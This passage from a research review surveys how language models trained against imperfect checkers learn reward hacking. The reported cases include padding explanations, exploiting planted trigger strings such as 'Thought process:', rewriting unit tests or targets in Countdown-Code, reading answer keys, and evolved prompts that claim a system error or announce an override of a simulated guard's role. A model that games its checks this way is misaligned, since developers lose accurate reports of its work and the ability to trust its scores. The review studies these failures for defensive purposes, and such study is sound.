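The two checkers that ignored extra citations led the model to pad its explanations. In one run, it went from citing about five features to more than eight, though only a few determined the decision. With the checker that rewarded only the decision, the model almost always decided correctly, so every output in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 steps.

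Random misreading lowered the final scores as much as padding did, but only the misreading was visible in the checker's own score. With 15% of features misread, the checker scored the trained model below its true score. The checker that rewarded citing enough features reported 0.94 when the true score was 0.67, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the run had succeeded.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that the damage grew with the product of two quantities, the rate of ranking mistakes and the share of training steps that produced an update. On this measure, checkers that overestimated quality did about 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that underestimated it. The language-model judge made few ranking mistakes and slightly underestimated quality, and its one run ended level with the exact score. The audit of this judge came after its training run, so the audit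 fits the result but didn't predict it.

The effect was smaller in ten repeat runs that used different software and, in some cases, a different model. Rewarding enough citations reduced the true score in every run, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. In three of the ten, the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, but none accounted for it.

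### Accepted errors that didn't grow

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* provides the strongest evidence against a general rule that training amplifies errors the checker accepts. The experiment relied on gaps in the original MBPP tests, which number about three per task, compared with about 105 in the extended suite, MBPP+. The researcher trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one with the original tests and the other with the extended tests. The researcher repeated this with five random seeds and fixed the main predictions in advance.

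An accepted error here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones. These errors made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. On new tasks, the copies trained with the original and extended tests ended 0.2 percentage points apart, and the data ruled out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points for the extended tests. The original tests did make the model look better than it was, since reward was about eight percentage points higher under them.

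Some accepted errors were not real errors, because the extended tests also have faults. A review of all 2,821 cases confirmed that 48% of the programs were wrong. The training signal could also clearly have done harm, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was an accepted error, and the update therefore rewarded only accepted errors.

To compare training with selection, the researcher took programs from untrained models, kept those that passed the original tests, and examined the wrong programs among them. In 9 of 11 recurring cases (7 of 11 with another way of averaging), the typical wrong output was at least as common among these accepted errors as among those from training. Accepted errors were also concentrated on the same tasks before and during training. They made up 46% of rewarded programs on tasks where the untrained model already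 had some, and 2% on the rest. These percentages are very close to what perfect copying predicts.

Four hundred steps might be too few for a rare shortcut to take over, so the researcher ran new 800-step experiments with two other small models. Accepted errors did not increase in either model, while the share of correct programs rose. The evidence against an increase in accepted errors is firm only for the DeepSeek model, where the experiment would probably have detected a rise of 3 or 4 percentage points over the full run. For the Llama model, it would have missed a 4-point rise nearly two times in three.

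The result was probably flat because the errors had little in common. In the largest recurring case, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for typical tricks, such as code written to deceive the tests, found none. A misunderstanding of one task doesn't help a model pass the next, whereas "Thought process:" works across tasks. The experiment didn't cover larger models or longer tasks, which might offer more general shortcuts.

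### Exploitability and error rate

In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the generator can find and repeat it. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the generator can't trigger cause a gradual loss of accuracy or stay bounded. Errors it can trigger lead to a plateau or a collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first.

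A checker's error rate can be a poor guide to how much harm its errors do in training. In one study, a model still reached 72% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without reversals. In another, five of ten runs against the same language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses, which the generator settled on within about 170 steps.

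The rule has exceptions. A Llama model collapsed when the reversal rate was only 30%, and random misreading did as much damage as padding in the experiments with an exact true score. The survey is not independent support for several of the results above, because its 58 studies include those on answer checkers, "Thought process:", rubrics and leaky tests.

The claim that exploitable errors cause collapse also risks being circular, because exploitable errors are defined as those that training can reinforce. The claim explains very little unless researchers can identify these errors before a run collapses. The audits of leaky tests and of flawed explanation checkers are early attempts to do so, but the leaky-test audit predicted only where the checker would accept errors, not whether those errors would spread.

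Gupta and Joshi list several gaps in the evidence. Of the 46 studies that trained a generator, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, few used one with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results depend on a single run or a single pairing of generator and judge. Some Qwen models may also have been trained on popular test questions before these studies, which would make almost any reward appear to work. For agents that carry out long tasks, researchers have audited the checkers but haven't yet studied training against them.

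The largest gap Gupta and Joshi identify is in theory. An existing analysis describes how random errors affect training, but they found no equivalent for errors that depend on what the generator writes. The growth condition that Moya and colleagues derived covers part of this case, but only at a single moment in training. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the effects, not their size, because the studies differ so much in their models, budgets and standards of correctness.

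## Are the learned failures new, or rare ones made common?

Most of the learned failures that researchers have traced to their origins were rare outputs that training made common, often after someone had planted them in the model. A few look more like inventions, though whether they count as new depends on how "new" is defined.

In the strictest sense, a failure is new if the original generator had no chance of producing it. By this standard, training a language model almost never produces new failures, or new successes, because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a distribution that gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. Every possible text therefore has some chance of appearing, unless the sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues,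 2025) notes that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would spell out a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts.

A failure can also count as new if it is too rare to appear in any sample a developer could realistically draw. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) points out that finite sampling can't distinguish such an output from an impossible one, and so asks only whether it appears within a feasible number of attempts. Training usually allows far more attempts than selection does. If an error occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a pool of 1,000 candidates has about a 10% chance of containing it. A training run that draws 256 outputs at each of 300 steps would contain about eight such errors on average.

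Finally, training can assemble a failure from parts that were each common. If a trick takes three steps, and the generator takes each one independently 1% of the time, the whole trick appears once in a million outputs. Qu describes a similar experiment with a useful skill, in which researchers taught a model two functions, f and g, but never showed it f(g(x)), and reinforcement learning then taught it the combination.

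In all three senses, the question has to be about kinds of output. Any particular page of text is extremely unlikely, so almost everything a model writes would be new if judged by exact wording alone.

### Predicting which loophole a generator finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) provide the most direct test of the second sense in *Which Loopholes Get Found*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from another language model, which compared each answer with the answer key. The researchers studied 14 patterns already known to fool some judges of this kind, such as a lone "{", the word "True", or a statement that the answer is correct.

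A pattern can earn a reward only if the generator writes it and the judge accepts it. Its exposure is the product of the two rates:

exposure = (how often the generator writes the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

The expected number of times a pattern is rewarded in each training step is the share of outputs that contain it, times the rate at which the judge accepts those outputs, times the 256 outputs in the step. A pattern that the generator writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step at the start.

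Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 outputs from the untrained generator and found only 19 with any of the 14 patterns, or about one in 9,200. Even a judge that accepted every such output would reward one only about once every 36 training steps.

They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some of the answers replaced by the 14 patterns. They made three versions of the model, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. The judges stayed the same, so a pattern's share of the examples could change without changing its chance of acceptance.

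The main experiment had 36 runs. Of these, 24 trained all three versions with each of four judges, once on easy problems and once on hard ones. Another nine trained the three versions on hard problems only, with three more judges held back to see whether the results would transfer. The last three runs were controls with nothing planted. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test outputs that contained it, were wrong and passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

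In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In five of those runs, that pattern did not rank first on either of the two rates alone. Lyu and colleagues then ran ten more tests, recording their predictions in advance. Four repeated earlier runs with a rule blocking one pattern. The other six used new versions with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the two rates ranked them differently.

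| Patterns ranked by | First exploit named, 12 main runs | 4 runs with a blocked pattern | 6 runs with two patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| How often the judge accepts them | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| How often the generator writes them | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The advantage is smaller for predicting which patterns training will exploit at all. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 over the 24 runs with the first four judges, and the judge's acceptance rate alone scored 0.937. The judge's overall accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, worse than chance.

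Exposure also helps explain why, in the earlier case, a more accurate, fine-tuned checker did worse in training than the ordinary model it came from. When Lyu and colleagues tested both as judges, the fine-tuned one accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems and the ordinary one on 13%. In training runs that started from the same three generators, the generator learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge every time and the ordinary judge once.

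### How rare is too rare?

In the main runs, training never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded outputs per step. Of the 21 planted runs on hard problems, 13 had a pattern above this level, and 12 of those ended in exploitation, while none of the other eight did. Each exploited pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began, and the time this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

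The three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps, while all three planted runs with the same judge and problems showed exploitation. In another run with an unplanted generator, the patterns appeared five times in 76,800 outputs, which was too rare for training to make them common.

That conclusion holds only for runs of about this length. If a judge accepted all 14 patterns every time, and they counted as a single pattern, the fitted relation between exposure and time implies that exploitation would appear after about 11,000 steps. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows why 300 steps without exploitation are weak evidence about a much longer run. The experiment also covers only one small generator and only patterns the researchers already knew to look for. In the main runs, planted text replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer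 would include by accident, although the six runs with two patterns needed only 3% to 3.8%.

### Hard problems and later takeovers

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the untrained generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts. There was none in the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight.

Much of this follows from how GRPO compares each output with its group's average. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all outputs on hard problems and about two thirds on easy ones. A pattern that passes half the time is therefore well above average on hard problems but below average on easy ones. Each accepted exploit also had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. But the easy and hard problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

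The first pattern to spread can later be replaced, because the average acceptance rate changes during training. In one run with two planted patterns, the generator first took up "{", which the judge accepted 69% of the time. Ten steps later "Thought process:" began to spread, and by step 300 it had replaced "{". The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time, but its initial exposure had been only a third that of "{". Once "{" filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, and only a pattern that passed more often could still gain.

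In six runs, a second pattern overtook the first, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often. In another run, the generator had already stopped producing the pattern with the higher acceptance rate, so the first pattern remained the most common. Initial exposure therefore predicts the first failure, but later failures depend on which patterns the generator still produces. A developer who audits only the starting model could miss the failure that eventually dominates.

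### Planting triggers in an exact checker

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in the checker instead of the generator. Their task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which software can check every answer exactly. They added one flaw at a time and trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered about 21% of the questions correctly and OLMo3-7B about 16%. The table gives their accuracy afterwards:

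| Planted flaw | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

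When the checker made random errors or rejected a format, the models learned more slowly but ended close to normal accuracy. When it accepted near misses, their answers soon passed almost every time, which left almost nothing to learn from. A narrower flaw wasn't always safer. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo.

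The two trigger words led to different results because different behaviour came with them. With "python", the models wrote Python-like code, which nothing executed, and then made up its output. With "Certainly", they added the word at the start of their answers and mostly solved the problem as before.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantages that outputs containing the trigger would have received from the exact checker. They call this average the conditional advantage. A positive value means that these outputs tend to be more accurate than other answers to the same question.

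They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

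A phrase that tended to appear in correct work spread whether or not it was frequent, and accuracy levelled off. A phrase that tended to appear in poor work caused a collapse if it was frequent at the start. In the "reason step by" run, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Less frequent phrases associated with poor work usually faded before training could reinforce them.

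"Less frequent" here means about 5% of outputs, or roughly 13 in every batch of 256. All these phrases were common by the standards of the previous experiment, so the runs show what training does with patterns that are easy to find. They provide little evidence about errors that occur once in a million outputs.

When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct instead, the model never produced the pattern "python" during training. It learned about as well as with an exact checker, even though its checker had the same flaw that had ruined the other two models.

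The models seem more inventive in another experiment, where a checker rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. At first, it rejected nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but added repetitive words that made the detector misclassify the text. Both models still learned the arithmetic, but took longer. A person asked to avoid English would probably think of using Chinese, but not of OLMo's solution, which depended on a weakness in that particular detector.

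Triggers also had to work reliably. When "python" got answers accepted only 80% of the time, training slowed but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the models stopped using it. This fits the calculation for hard and easy problems, because a trick that passes half the time becomes a disadvantage once honest answers pass more often than that.

Finally, Egashira and colleagues alternated between the flawed checker and the exact one. Using the exact checker at every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays. This only slightly slowed the "python" collapse, and preventing it required the exact checker at every second step. The triggers mostly survived because the models learned to combine them with correct work. The flawed checker then passed every output and so provided no training signal, which meant that only the exact checker affected what the models learned.

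### Cheating inherited from another model

Generators can also pick up a failure from their training data without anybody intending it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle in two files. One contained the numbers, the target and a space for the solution, and the other contained the test. The model could edit both files, so it could solve the puzzle, change the target to an easier one, or rewrite the test to always pass. Software that the model could not alter calculated the true score, which played no part in training.

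Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Following common practice, they kept every example that passed the test. Because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, about 1.2% of the examples they kept were cheats.

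After the fine-tuning, all six models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The other four cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero, so the cheats in the examples had caused the increase.

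Llama-3.2-3B cheated only modestly when cheats made up 1.2% of the examples, but its cheating rate reached about 80% when they made up 5% or more of a smaller set.

Using an imperfect checker to filter outputs therefore let a few errors into the fine-tuning data, and training against the same kind of checker then made such errors the normal output.

The examples also determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two that had learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Nobody had planted that method, so it is a better candidate for a new failure. But it takes only two ordinary steps, computing an expression and editing a number, and may have been uncommon rather than new.

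Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models programming problems from HumanEval, where the models cheated by copying expected answers from the visible tests into their programs rather than by rewriting the tests. Another language model judged which programs did this, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human ones. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share with copied answers rose from 4% before any training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The copying was already present at a low rate, and training on a different task made it more common, which is the kind of generalization that shared weights make possible.

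### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, looked for a failure that nobody had planted. In each task, a model sees descriptions of some trains, labelled by whether they travel east, and must give a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A checker that only tests whether the answer gives the right labels will also accept a list of the eastbound trains by name. To detect such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and tested the same answer again, because a general rule still works after the renaming but a list of names doesn't.

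Each model attempted 1,000 tasks once:

| Model | Lists that passed as rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, low, medium and high reasoning effort | 0, 32, 83 |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3 7B and 32B | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, trained for longer | 13 |
| Eight models without this kind of training | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. The comparison is suggestive, but the groups differ in other ways, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Such training doesn't always produce the shortcut, since neither OLMo-3 model used it. And a model that produced no lists in 1,000 attempts could still produce them at a rate of about one in 500.

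Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the stricter checker that renames the trains. When the model was trained with the original checker, its scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The original checker's score then kept rising while the stricter checker's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. No gap appeared when the model was trained with the stricter checker. They ran each condition only once, but the gap's late start is what the exposure account would predict for a pattern that begins rare and needs time to collect rewards.

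The simplest form of the shortcut takes little invention, because the model only has to copy the task's own statements about which trains go east. GPT-5 also produced a disguised form, which used the syntax of a general rule but named individual cars.

### Messages that grew more complex

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest candidate for a failure built up during training. It simulates a smartphone in which AI agents answer questions and carry out tasks, using apps such as email and a calendar. Its checker compares some details exactly and uses a language model to judge free text. On search tasks, it grades only the agent's final message to the user.

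When Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version of this checker, it learned to fill that message with code. The code became increasingly complex until the judge could no longer process it correctly and accepted messages that contained no answer. In their example, a user asks which contact appears in the most calendar events. The reply introduces the result but gives a long series of nested conditions instead of a name. An extra check on the style of the message stopped the exploit.

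The gradual growth suggests how training could reach an output that sampling would never find. If slightly more code makes acceptance slightly more likely, the effect compounds over rounds, as it does with graded scores. Each step is common given the one before, even if the final output was vanishingly rare in the original model. However, Froger and colleagues describe one exploit and give no rates for the untrained agent or acceptance rates by complexity, so the untrained agent may occasionally have written messages like this too.

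### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A larger dispute about useful skills raises the same question. Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only makes a model produce more reliably what it could already produce sometimes, while others hold that it can add abilities.

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this advantage. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard but solvable GSM8K problems and found at least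 one valid solution for 24 of them.

Some of the 2026 evidence supports the sharpening view. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes a test on 30 problems with 64 attempts each. The original model solved 20. The trained model solved 19, none of them among the ten that the original had missed. Bangera and Gupta also argue for sharpening in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), which followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints. The model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. But the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that this share usually falls.

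The case for added abilities rests largely on different training methods. ProRL, the best known, trains for much longer on varied tasks and periodically resets the reference model it measures distance from. *What Broke & Why* leaves open whether such a method can do what its own did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities it started with.

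The same training can give both results in different models. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training with an exact checker slightly lowered the share of questions that Qwen solved within 16 attempts at a low sampling temperature, from 93.8% to 91.0%, but raised OLMo's share from 81.0% to 96.2%.

Qu argues that the answer depends on what the model can already do. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more common. If it has every component skill but almost never combines them, training can teach the combination, provided the model produces some complete solutions to reward. If components are missing, reinforcement learning alone will probably fail. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some had mastered every component but didn't improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples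 was enough to get learning started.

### What the dispute implies for failures

If training only sharpens the generator, a developer can find future failures by sampling the untrained generator heavily, running the checker, and studying the errors it accepts. For their 300-step runs, Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples from each starting model to find every pattern that could be exploited first. Longer runs would need larger samples because they give rarer patterns time to spread.

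Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do, that offers little protection against a failure that was already possible. In the two worst cases in *Countdown-Code*, cheating rose from almost none to more than 80% of outputs, which is consistent with the sharpening view. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's outputs can introduce new reasoning patterns, while reinforcement learning doesn't. The inherited cheating fits this distinction, with the fine-tuning examples supplying the method and reinforcement learning making it common.

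If training can also build new combinations, an audit of the starting model will miss some failures however large the sample. The later takeovers are a milder case, since those patterns were present at the start but didn't look like the main danger. Qu's results suggest a limit on what training can build, because a combination that never appears earns no reward. That limit is weaker when the checker gives partial credit or becomes slightly easier to fool at each stage, as may have happened with the growing messages in Gaia2.

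The evidence from pass@k doesn't automatically apply to failures, because it measures how often models find correct solutions. A hard problem may have only a few correct solutions, while a flawed checker may accept a great many wrong outputs, and training needs to find only one kind that works across tasks. A model could therefore gain no new mathematical ability from training and still learn a failure that nobody had seen it produce before.

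## Can a generator adapt without being retrained?

A generator can adapt without being retrained, because earlier verdicts can influence its later outputs through a conversation, a saved prompt, a collection of high-scoring programs or a developer's memory, as well as through model weights. "Inference time", the usual name for whatever happens after training, therefore covers both fixed and adaptive generators. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point.

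| Procedure | What carries verdicts forward | What can adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | Nothing | Nothing |
| Revision after feedback | The conversation | Later drafts of one answer |
| Prompt optimization | A saved prompt | Answers to all later tasks |
| Evolutionary search | A population of high scorers | Later candidates for one problem |
| Test-time training | The weights | Later attempts at the test problems |
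| Revision by developers | The developers' decisions | Later versions of the system |

### Revising an essay for a judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied revision after feedback using 23 college application essays. One copy of a language model graded an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes. A second copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Each copy could see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 series of essays per model.

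Three human graders scored every version using the same rubric, and no grader saw two versions from the same series. A fresh copy of the judge also scored each version without access to the conversation that produced it.

With GPT-3.5, the scores from the judge in the loop rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell by the last round. Both scores kept improving only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

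However, the scores from the fresh copy, which was the fixed checker in this experiment, stayed close to the human ones. The judge in the loop had its own earlier advice and the writer's attempts to follow it in its context, so its standard could shift from round to round. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a checker drifting during a conversation than of a writer exploiting a fixed checker's errors.

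Pan, Jones and colleagues, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), studied models whose outputs affect the world and then return as inputs, such as an agent that rereads its old tweets while trying to increase engagement. The tweets became more toxic as they became more engaging. Pan, Jones and colleagues report that neither larger models nor better prompts solved the problem. This doesn't contradict the milder result for GPT-4, because they measured harmful side effects instead of inflated scores. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could learn to game a task's specification just by reflecting on earlier attempts within the conversation.

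*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) reports on agents built on newer models, which repeatedly revised code using results from public tests. The researchers checked the code on hidden tasks. The public results improved but the hidden ones didn't in 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU code and 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems. The overall share of such attempts rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate tricks. The rise doesn't by itself show that the agents adapted, since choosing the best of 100 independent attempts would also widen the gap between public and hidden results.

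### A prompt that learned the judge's vocabulary

Unlike revising a single answer, revising a saved prompt affects every task that uses it. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote the prompt for a system that finds software defects. The judge favoured certain technical terms, and the new prompt made the system begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. Wahi reports that the share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision of the defect reports didn't change.

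In the same project, some runs found and read the answer key. Those runs scored 100% on all six test suites, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for runs that didn't read it.

Anyone can read a saved prompt and restore an older version, which is much harder when what a model learned in training is spread across billions of weights. But people who read a short instruction may not foresee how it will affect the outputs for thousands of inputs.

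### Evolving programs for a high score

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. A language model writes altered versions of the better ones, a checker scores them, and the highest scorers become the parents of the next generation. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works this way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several, but it also exploited loopholes in the checkers.

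One experiment used a logic puzzle in which three guards stand in front of doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only when asked about the prize behind Door A. A program may ask two yes/no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

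Within minutes, the search found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. It averaged only $83, because the cheap models struggled with questions about how they would answer another question. Later programs changed the wording:

| What the question did | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Asked the logically correct question | $83 |
| Stated it more clearly | $93, then $94 |
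| Called it an objective fact-check | $96 |
| Told the guard to answer as the truthful one | $98 |
| Claimed that a system error required the truth | $103 |
| Announced an override of the guard's role | $110 |

The last version asks whether the $110 is behind a particular door, a question a real liar would answer falsely. The program earned a perfect score without solving the puzzle, and no weights changed. A very large pool of independent samples might also have contained an override, but here the scores guided the search to one, because each change of wording scored a little higher than the one before.

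A checker's blind spot can affect results even without trickery. In another experiment, the prompt specified a way to tile square grids of any size, but the checker tested only perfect-square sizes. The resulting program was optimal on all the perfect squares tested and inconsistent on other sizes.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports an exploit that looks accidental. The task was to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is limited. One evolved program left out the step that shortened its list to the allowed length, so it kept everything, and the checker never compared the list's length with the limit. A later program in the same project changed code that was supposed to stay fixed. The researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier result.

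Mathematicians interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describe such exploits as common and hard to foresee. In one, a program redefined what the length of a list meant. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that once a flawed program has the top score, its descendants can inherit the flaw and take over the population. Reddy and Karmakar's directed search against a frozen checker was a simple version of the same loop.

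The risk also depends on what the search is allowed to change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. In one case, a missing memory limit triggered an error, and the program caught it and carried on as if the limit didn't exist.

Evolutionary search doesn't always make good use of its feedback, though. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search while generating far less text.

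### Updating weights on the test problem

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it works on the problems it has to solve. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents TTT-Discover, which runs reinforcement learning on a single problem with a graded score. The goal is one exceptional solution, so it doesn't matter whether the model gets better at anything else.

Fitting the checker closely is harmless here if the checker is exact. For example, if a program correctly computes the size of a mathematical object, an object with a record score is a record, however the model found it. But if the checker has a loophole, the model gets many updates to find it, and the effects of graded scores compound over rounds, as in ordinary training.

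A related method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains the model on a whole set of test problems without an answer key, rewarding answers that match the model's own majority vote. This checker isn't fixed, because the majority changes as the model learns. Rewarding a common wrong answer can also make it more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies these false rewards as a weakness of TTRL and adds outside tools to check the answers.

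### When the developer is the feedback loop

A developer who edits a prompt after each failed test, or keeps whichever settings score best, is also using the checker's verdicts to adapt the system around the model, even if the model itself stays fixed.

The project with the vocabulary-matching prompt is an example involving a judge. Its developers tuned the judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 repositories, it agreed 51.9% of the time. The smaller set may have been easier, but tuning to its peculiarities probably explains part of the drop.

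Held-out tests can leak in the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers ran a small search, checked measures it hadn't optimized, worked out why those lagged, and ran a larger search. This is sensible engineering, but each change they make to the setup in response to the held-out results makes those results a little less independent of the next search.

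### Combining random guesses

Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) ask how many questions an analyst can answer accurately from a fixed dataset when each question may depend on earlier answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) apply the idea to machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit answers and see their scores.

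Suppose the checker is a test set of m yes/no items, and a candidate's score is the fraction it gets right. Its true score is its accuracy on new items from the same source. The two scores differ by chance because the test is a sample.

If someone fixes k candidates in advance, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²m)

The worst overestimate therefore grows like √(log k / m), which is 0.026 for k = 1,000 and m = 10,000. With the constants included, there is a 95% chance that every score is within 2.3 percentage points of its true value. If all 1,000 candidates are random guesses, the best will score about 51.6% on average.

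If candidates may depend on earlier scores, the overestimate can grow like √(k/m), which is 0.316 for the same numbers. Blum and Hardt prove this by combining random guesses:

1. Fill in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every item.
2. Submit them all. The scores cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.
3. Keep the sheets that scored above 50%. There are about 500, and they average 50.4%.
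4. For each item, take the majority answer among the sheets kept, and submit the result as a new sheet.

On average, about 252 of the 500 sheets have the right answer to an item and 248 have the wrong one. Chance alone often produces a margin of 22 votes either way, so an average lead of four is small. But the right answer has this slight advantage on every item, so the majority is right about 57% of the time. On new items the method is still right 50% of the time, because every answer came from a coin toss.

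Reversing every answer on the low-scoring sheets and including them too raises the score to 60%. The overestimate is then roughly √(k/m) divided by π. With 10,000 items, the two approaches compare as follows:

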